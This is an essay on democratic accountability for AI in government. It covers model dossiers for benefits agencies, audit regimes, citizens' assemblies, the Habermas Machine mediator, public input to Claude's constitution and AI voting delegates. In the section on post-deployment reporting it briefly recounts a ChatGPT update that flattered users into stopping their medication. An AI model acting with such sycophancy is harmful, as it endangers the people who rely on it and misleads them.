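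Under these rules, an AI system could propose how dangerous a model must be before its developer has to test it thoroughly, and an accountable person would accept or reject that threshold. Caputo acknowledges that the comparison with agencies is imperfect. Procedures restrain officials partly because officials dislike losing in court and can lose their jobs. These deterrents don't work on software, so any penalty has to fall on the people who choose and run it.

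### A benefits agency replaces its model

Suppose an agency uses a program to help decide 100,000 disability claims a year and wants to replace it with a newer model. Caputo would first require a "Model and System Dossier", which would become part of the official record that courts review. He would require extensive documentation for a system like this, but little for a program that sorts mail.

| Part of the dossier | What the agency might record |
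|---|---|
| Role | The program recommends; caseworkers check refusals and overturn 4% of them |
| Data | Past claims, with few from people without a fixed address |
| Performance | Error rates overall and for each group of claimants |
| Stress tests | Results on incomplete, unusual and forged files |
| Monitoring | Monthly checks, and the error rate that triggers a review |
| Explanations | What the program can show about one refusal, and how reliable that is |
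| Change log | Every retraining, with the reason |
| Responsibility | The official who can authorise changes |
| Supplier | Auditors' access, trade secrets, and the right to move to another supplier |

The agency then runs both models on the same year of claims.

| Claimants | Claims | Old model approves | New model approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical conditions | 80,000 | 48,000 (60%) | 51,200 (64%) |
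| Mental illness | 20,000 | 12,000 (60%) | 9,000 (45%) |
| All | 100,000 | 60,000 (60%) | 60,200 (60.2%) |

The overall approval rate hardly changes, but 3,000 fewer people with mental illness get the benefit because the new model gives more weight to hospital records, which they are less likely to have.

Caputo's second device requires new procedure for any "material" change to a model. A change can be material because it alters the results, the factors behind them, the groups they affect or the basic design of the system. This one alters at least the factors and the groups. The agency would have to update the dossier, give public notice and explain what it expects to happen. That is less than the full process for a new regulation, but claimants would learn which evidence to send, and a mental health charity could object that parliament never made hospital records a condition of the benefit.

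American agencies might answer that the written rule hasn't changed, and that the Supreme Court has barred judges from requiring public comment when an agency reinterprets a rule. Caputo replies that a model in effect amends the rule if it changes the standard claimants must meet. This seems right for the 3,000 people who would lose the benefit, though a court could find it hard to say where reinterpretation ends and amendment begins.

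The agency would set the threshold for a material change in advance. If the threshold were five percentage points for any group, ten updates that each cut approvals by one and a half points could lower them by fifteen points without any single update reaching it. To prevent this, the agency should compare each version with the last one that went through public notice. The test also has to include enough cases. With only 100 past claims from people with mental illness, the margin of error on their approval rate would be about ten points either way. An agency that rents its model needs a contract that bars the supplier from changing it without telling the agency.

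Suppose the agency adopts the model and a refused claimant sues. Under "deference to audit", Caputo's third device, the judge would ask whether the agency had tested the model properly, kept its logs and obtained independent verification, rather than trust the agency's expertise or evaluate the model herself. If the agency had done these things, she would presume that the technical part of the decision was reasonable unless the claimant showed a specific flaw, such as a test that left out people without a fixed address. She would not presume this if the agency had tested only overall accuracy.

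If the claimant won, cancelling all 100,000 decisions could leave thousands of people waiting for money. Caputo suggests judges could often send decisions back without cancelling them. In this case, the agency might have to reconsider its 11,000 refusals of people with mental illness.

An audit cannot determine whether hospital records should count so heavily, so the judge should not defer on that point. Caputo would make agencies state such value choices on the record. Judges would depend on auditors for the technical part, much as they now depend on agencies. This is an improvement only if the auditors are independent and test the system itself.

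### Paperwork and captured auditors

The history Caputo recounts is a reason to fear that audits will become paperwork. He says his proposal fails if auditing costs rise in step with the complexity of the systems, because the dossier would then just add more procedure. Engin and colleagues describe an earlier failure of this kind. International banking rules known as Basel II required large banks to disclose their risk models, but regulators often couldn't tell whether the models worked, as became clear in the 2008 financial crisis.

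New York City has required bias audits of some automated hiring tools since 2023. Lucas Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked 391 employers and found 18 that had published an audit. Some of the others may not have needed one, because the law applies only when the tool carries enough weight in the decision, and employers judge that for themselves. So when an employer hasn't published an audit, outsiders can't tell whether it is exempt or breaking the law.

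Another problem is that auditors may depend on the people they audit, as the pollution audits in Gujarat showed. Caputo recommends a combination of audit units inside agencies, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office, and a central body to review the systems with the greatest impact. Some of these are more independent of the president than others. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, and a central reviewer in the president's budget office would also answer to him. The Government Accountability Office works for Congress, so it is the best placed of the four to report that a system the president favours doesn't work.

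### Canadian and American rules

Canada already has a simpler version of the dossier. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire before they use software to make or support administrative decisions. Their answers determine which of four impact levels the system falls under, ranging from brief and reversible effects to permanent ones. Software may decide without a person directly involved at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. Departments must also publish the assessment, explain decisions and tell people how to challenge them.

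Canada reserves decisions mostly by how serious and reversible their effects are, which is easier to apply than a test based on conflicts of value. Its weakness is that each department fills in its own questionnaire. In 2024 researchers led by Joanna Redden listed 303 AI tools that Canadian public bodies had used or tried. At the time, the government had published only about 18 assessments. Many of the tools fell outside the directive because they were older or made no decisions about people, so the gap doesn't show how often departments broke the rules, but it does mean the public could read assessments for very few of the tools.

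The Office of Management and Budget set the American rules in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. It told agencies to adopt AI faster and set minimum practices for "high-impact" uses, including testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency must stop using a system that doesn't comply, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. Agencies had until April 2026 to put the practices in place, so some agencies that left the safeguards blank in the 2025 inventory may still have had time to comply.

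A memorandum is easy to replace, as M-25-21 showed when it superseded a Biden administration memorandum that was only a year old. Caputo proposes writing the dossier into administrative law, so that a claimant could go to court over a missing test. At present, claimants depend largely on the executive to enforce its own instructions.

Public registers have had a slow start elsewhere too. Britain made its register of algorithmic tools mandatory for central government departments in 2024, but a parliamentary committee found only 33 entries as of January 2025. These figures show whether departments publish forms, but good evidence on whether the forms lead to fewer wrong decisions is hard to find.

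### Expiry dates and appeals

If a delegation has an expiry date, its supporters have to persuade the legislature to renew it, instead of its critics having to persuade the legislature to end it. But renewal can become routine. In the United States, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 every year since.

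Texas has had more success. Since 1977 most of its state agencies have faced abolition on a fixed date unless the legislature votes to keep them, and the legislature has abolished dozens. A permanent staff examines each agency beforehand and publishes its findings, so legislators don't have to rely on the agency's own account. An expiry date for benefits software would need similar preparation, including a recent trial run of the work without the software.

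Appeals correct mistakes one case at a time, and they can also introduce new ones. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* imagines wealthy parents contesting low grades that their children deserved. Suppose a program gives 1,000 pupils low grades, 50 of them wrong. If 15 of those 50 pupils appeal successfully, and so do 20 whose grades were right, the number of wrong grades rises to 55. The essay concludes that review should cover the performance of the whole tool as well as individual cases.

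That is a reason to connect appeals to audits, but appeals are still needed because a wrongly refused claimant needs her money before the next audit. A law could require that once a tribunal has found the same error in ten cases, the agency must recheck every decision it made in the same way and publish the result. Under such a law, Australia's benefits department could not have kept accepting the tribunal's individual rulings against Robodebt while still sending debt letters.

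## How citizens could set the aims themselves

Audits and appeals can show whether a program follows the law, but they don't help citizens decide what the law should require. In the flood example, the choice of target measure also determined the plan, so citizens who want to control the outcome need a way to choose and revise that measure. One proposal is to ask everybody what they want and have an AI system combine the answers, but this has a problem that better software cannot fix.

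### A vote that goes round in circles

Suppose a town can afford only one of three things, and three equal groups of residents rank them like this:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flood defences | Clinics | Schools |
| 2 | Clinics | Schools | Flood defences |
| 3 | Schools | Flood defences | Clinics |

The town's residents prefer flood defences to clinics, clinics to schools, and schools to flood defences, each by two to one. Whatever the town builds, two thirds of them would have preferred one particular alternative. If the mayor holds a vote on any two options and then a vote between the winner and the third, the option she leaves until last always wins.

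Kenneth Arrow proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that no voting rule fully escapes this problem. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of personal rankings into a group ranking that never goes round in a circle and also meets three modest conditions:

- if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group;
- the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two;
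- no single person's ranking always prevails.

Practical voting rules usually break the second condition. Suppose the three groups have 40, 35 and 25 members. Under a rule that gives two points for a first place and one for a second, clinics win with 110 points to 105 for flood defences. Under the Schulze method, which disregards the narrowest defeat in a three-way cycle, flood defences win. But if the town then removed clinics, which had already lost, schools would beat flood defences by 60 to 40.

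An AI system that "aggregates preferences" has to apply some rule of this kind, even if its designers never wrote one down. A more intelligent system faces the same limits, because the theorem covers every way of turning the rankings into a result. Residents who lose under the chosen rule but would have won under another can fairly ask why the designers didn't choose the other one.

One reason to let citizens talk before they vote is that discussion may make voting cycles less likely. Cycles disappear when people judge all the options along one scale, such as cost, and like an option less the further it is from their favourite. Christian List and colleagues found in 2013 that discussion brought people's rankings closer to this pattern, mainly on issues that had received little public attention.

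### Ireland's assembly and France's climate convention

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen by lot to resemble the population, who hear experts and campaigners, discuss an issue and vote on recommendations. In 2016 Ireland's parliament set up an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge, and asked it to consider the constitution's near-total ban on abortion. After five weekends, 64% of the members voted to allow abortion for any reason. In a referendum in May 2018, 66.4% of voters chose to repeal the ban, and by the end of the year parliament had legalised abortion up to 12 weeks. The law adopted the assembly's main recommendation but was narrower than some of the others.

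Other Irish proposals have done less well. An earlier convention, in which a third of the members were politicians, led to the 2015 referendum that legalised same-sex marriage, but its proposal to lower the voting age never reached a referendum. Another assembly proposed that the constitution oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care. The government weakened this to a promise to "strive" to support it, and in 2024 voters rejected the new text by almost three to one.

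In 2019 the French government asked 150 citizens how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. They produced 149 proposals. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass their work on "without filter", but he immediately turned down three proposals, including a tax on dividends. Ministers and parliament weakened many others. The citizens wanted to ban domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the 2021 climate law set the limit at two and a half. In March 2021 the news site Reporterre found that the government had taken up only about 10% of the proposals unchanged. The government, which also counted partial adoption, claimed far more. The citizens rated the government's response an average of 3.3 out of 10.

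Part of the difference is that Ireland asked its citizens about one article of the constitution, which only a referendum could change, while France asked for a programme affecting most of the economy, from which ministers were free to choose. The two countries also asked for different kinds of judgement. The French government had already set the aim and the target measure, so its citizens spent nine months on the means, where experts have the greatest advantage. The Irish assembly weighed a woman's freedom against the protection of the unborn, which is much closer to choosing an aim.

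An assembly's size limits what it can settle alone. If 52% of a country holds a view, there is about one chance in three that most of a random 99 people will oppose it. The people who accept an invitation may also differ from those who decline. In Ireland the public could vote afterwards, which also answers Lafont's worry that assemblies bypass citizens who haven't been convinced.

### The Habermas Machine

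Assemblies are slow and expensive, and confident speakers can dominate them. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system of language models that takes over the mediator's work. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas. Participants deal only with the machine and never address one another. A group of about five people might consider whether to lower the voting age to 16:

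1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. One model drafts many statements that the group might accept.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how she would rank the drafts.
4. The Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and selects the best drafts, which the participants then rank themselves.
5. Each person criticises the winning draft, and the system uses the criticisms to produce a revised version in the same way.

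The machine therefore contains a voting rule that its designers chose. They could have added up scores for how much each person liked each draft. But this would mean comparing the strength of different people's feelings and would reward anyone who exaggerated, as Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*

The 2024 experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In 75 groups, one member acted as the mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the more popular statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. But the human mediators were not professionals, and outside raters saw no significant difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised people's opinions.

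Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the share of a group on the larger side of an issue minus the share on the smaller side. Agreement rose by about eight percentage points after mediation, but not in groups that only read one another's opinions. The private mediation may matter more than the AI, because groups seemed to converge about as much when they had preferred the human mediator's statement. Minorities made up 29% of the divided groups on average. Their views had about the same weight in the first statements and more, about 36%, in the revised ones.

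Another 200 people, chosen to resemble the UK population, used the system in three weekly sessions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts. But these participants heard no experts, and the system doesn't check facts, so a group can agree on a well-written statement that is based on a factual error.

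Experiments with AI that moderates live group chats have been less encouraging. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), 879 people discussed how to divide real money among charities. A language model facilitator did not significantly improve consensus. Participants still preferred having it, mostly because they found it more inclusive, although measures of who took part showed no improvement. People also trusted the process more in the same conditions where the facilitator had pushed the outcome in a particular direction. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay (2025) gave 281 groups a problem in which each member held different information. An AI facilitator got people to share more of it, but neither AI nor human facilitators significantly improved the final decision.

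The charity experiment suggests that participants' trust is a poor test of whether a model is steering them. Organisers could instead give the same opinions to two models from different companies and publish both statements. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants the rankings the machine predicted for them, so they can correct mistakes. This matters most for people whose writing the model interprets poorly, such as those who write in non-standard English. Some people may not take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) notes that certain groups are significantly less willing to accept AI mediation.

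Other critics object to consensus as the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, and that Habermas never wanted discussion arranged to produce consensus. The designers reply that a group statement can record a disagreement. That is a fair reply for a discussion, but a recorded disagreement doesn't supply the definite measure that a target needs.

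So far the machine has worked with small groups. For 1,000 residents, its designers suggest 100 virtual tables of ten people. The machine would merge the tables' statements in clusters of ten, then merge the ten results into one. Residents could check each level, but who sits where could affect the outcome. If a bare majority prevailed at each level, a position could win with the support of six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 of the 1,000 residents. The machine selects statements with broader support than that, which reduces the danger, but a lottery should still assign the seats.

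### Public votes on a chatbot's principles

Citizens could also help write the rules that AI models follow. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly by having a model judge answers against a written list of principles, called a constitution. In 2023 the company and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans what the list should contain. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and voted on one another's through Polis, a website that groups people by how they vote. The organisers kept the statements with support across the groups and turned them into principles.

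About half of the ideas in the public's constitution matched those in Anthropic's own. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. Anthropic trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in a test covering nine social categories and did about as well at language, maths and giving helpful answers. The two models had similar political leanings.

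Seeking support across groups leaves some disputes unresolved. Some participants wanted AI to put the common good above individual rights, others wanted it to put individual liberty first, and the constitution included neither statement. The model still has to answer questions that involve this conflict, so its other principles and its training data determine its answers in ways nobody can see.

In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) point out that the process offered no formal guarantees about whose views would count. They suggest treating the choice of principles as an election with several winners. Suppose a constitution has room for ten principles, and 60% of voters want one set of ten while 40% want another. Simple majority voting gives the larger group all ten places, while a proportional rule gives it six and the smaller group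 four. The proportional list represents more people, but it may contain principles that contradict each other.

Developers have adopted little of this. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution, written by its own staff with comments from outside experts. In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams to design methods of public participation. Two years later it surveyed about 1,000 people around the world and changed some of the rules for model behaviour that respondents disagreed with. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, find that OpenAI's 2023 programme relied on several shared, largely unstated assumptions, and suggest that other forms of participation might come from outside the industry. Each company decided which of the public's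 answers to use.

### Delegates that predict their owners' views

Few people have time to discuss every public decision, so some researchers propose giving each citizen an AI delegate that votes or negotiates for her. How well a delegate can predict her views depends on the test. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues built agents from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans, and the agents matched people's survey answers 85% as well as those people matched their own answers two weeks later. But *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), by Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues, tested agents on 19 new studies and found an average correlation of only about 0.2 between an agent's answers and those of the person it represented. The agents did worse on political questions than on social ones, and better for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.

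Unequal accuracy can do more harm than low accuracy. Suppose 5,200 of a city's 10,000 voters favour a new tram. If delegates misread 15% of the people on each side, they cast 5,140 votes for it and the majority still wins. If they misread 25% of the supporters and only 10% of the opponents, they cast 4,380 votes for it and the tram loses.

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public website where such delegates already debate. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes on her views, and joins discussions while she is away. It writes an opinion for her and ranks possible group statements, and she can change any of this later. Opinions that agents wrote from notes alone were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Similarity doesn't measure accuracy, and only 33 opinions came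 from topic interviews, but the results suggest that the agents were partly giving the language model's usual answer instead of their users'.

Users rarely corrected their agents. Only 8 of the 91 people who submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the site ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied with what their agents submitted, or may never have checked it. The winning statements were also vague. Two AI judges gave them average scores of 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how readily a policymaker could act on them.

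A delegate that perfectly predicts what somebody thinks today can still miss what she would think after a discussion. Before the British sessions on asylum, such a delegate would have reported 39% support, not the 51% found afterwards. A better delegate might predict the later view too, but its owner still wouldn't have heard the arguments, so she couldn't defend the view to a neighbour or notice when the reasons for it no longer held. This matters little when the delegate applies an opinion she has already formed, such as supporting any cycle lane under a certain price. It matters much more when the delegate decides how many euros a person's ordeal should count for, since most people have no view on that until somebody makes them think about it.

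### Eight places to ask the public

Choosing a constitution affects only one stage of building an AI system. Bachmann and colleagues identify others where the people affected could have a say. For a program that assesses benefit claims, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What citizens could decide |
|---|---|
| Authorisation | Whether software should assess claims at all, and how accurate it must be |
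| Data | Which personal records it may learn from |
| Labels | Which past decisions count as correct examples |
| Model design | How much accuracy to give up for clearer explanations |
| Objectives | How bad a wrongful refusal is compared with a wrongful payment |
| Fine-tuning | Which principles it follows when dealing with claimants |
| Deployment | Whether its test results are good enough |
| Daily use | Which new information it may consult |

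Different stages call for different voting rules. If five people would accept error rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 30%, the average is 8%, but the median, or middle answer, is 3%. The fifth person could raise the average by naming a higher figure, but that would not change the median.

Bachmann and colleagues would also test whether the finished system responds to the public. Equal treatment isn't enough, because a system that ignores everyone also treats them equally. A more useful requirement is that a person should never get a result she likes less because she stated a preference. Testers could run the system with and without her stated preference and count how often it fails this requirement.

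Hardly anyone would want to vote at all eight stages, and few people could judge a model's design without help. Authorisation and objectives are the best places to start, because they determine what the program is for. But decisions at the other stages can undo those choices. If citizens say that wrongful refusals are the worst error, and engineers then train the program on decisions by unusually strict caseworkers, the program may learn to refuse too many people.

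Citizens may discover such problems only after the program is in use. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose a system that collects reports from affected people, looks for patterns and triggers action when it finds them. They argue that a public vote before launch isn't enough, because democratic consent has to continue for as long as somebody governs. They base the system on the American register of suspected vaccine side effects, which officials check for problems reported unusually often. Those reports helped show that heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination mainly affected younger men.

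Reports can reveal harms that no auditor thought to test for. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT agree with users so readily that it encouraged some of them to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later, after complaints spread on social media. Complaints about a fault that affects a few hundred benefit claimants would be unlikely to spread that way. Claimants who are ill or afraid of losing their benefits may not report anything, so an agency can't treat a lack of reports as proof that a program works.

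### Making the answer binding

None of these AI methods yet gives citizens binding power over an aim. The researchers or the company choose the questions and decide what to do with the answers. Public consultations usually have the same weakness. Schneier on Security describes several that use AI to gather opinions, including work on open tools that the Scottish Parliament is funding. These consultations may help legislators hear from more people, but legislators don't have to act on what they hear.

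Some designs without AI go further. In 2004 British Columbia asked 160 citizens, chosen by lot, to review its voting system, and the government promised beforehand to put any change they proposed to a referendum. In 2005, 57.7% of voters supported their proposal, short of the 60% the government required. In Belgium's German-speaking region, a permanent council of citizens chosen by lot has picked the topics for citizens' assemblies since 2019. The council cannot make law, but parliament must discuss each assembly's recommendations and give reasons for rejecting any of them.

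Cities can give citizens binding power over smaller sums. Aarau in Switzerland let residents vote on how to spend part of its budget. The voting rule in effect gives each voter an equal share of the money to put towards projects she supports, so a narrow majority can't spend everything. In *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a handbook he introduces with Majumdar and colleagues, Pournaras reports that fairer voting methods like this produce more winning projects and represent more voters, though he is describing his own field of research.

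Switzerland's national system comes closest to letting citizens set an aim. Anyone who collects 100,000 signatures within 18 months can force a vote on a change to the constitution, and the change is binding if it wins a majority of voters and of cantons. Citizens write the question themselves, although well-funded groups find it easier to collect signatures. Parliament still influences what happens after the vote. In 2014 voters narrowly approved annual limits on immigration, and two years later parliament passed a law that contained no such limits.

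A country could combine parts of these designs to set the value of sparing one person a flood. Every five years, an assembly chosen by lot would hear from engineers and flood victims, study which plans would be chosen under each possible figure, and recommend a figure. Parliament would have to vote on it without amending it. If Parliament rejected it, voters would choose between the new figure and the old one in a referendum. AI could summarise thousands of submissions for the assembly, as long as members could read the originals. The law would also have to bar ministries and their software from using any other figure, or an engineer could still change the result by entering a different one in a spreadsheet.
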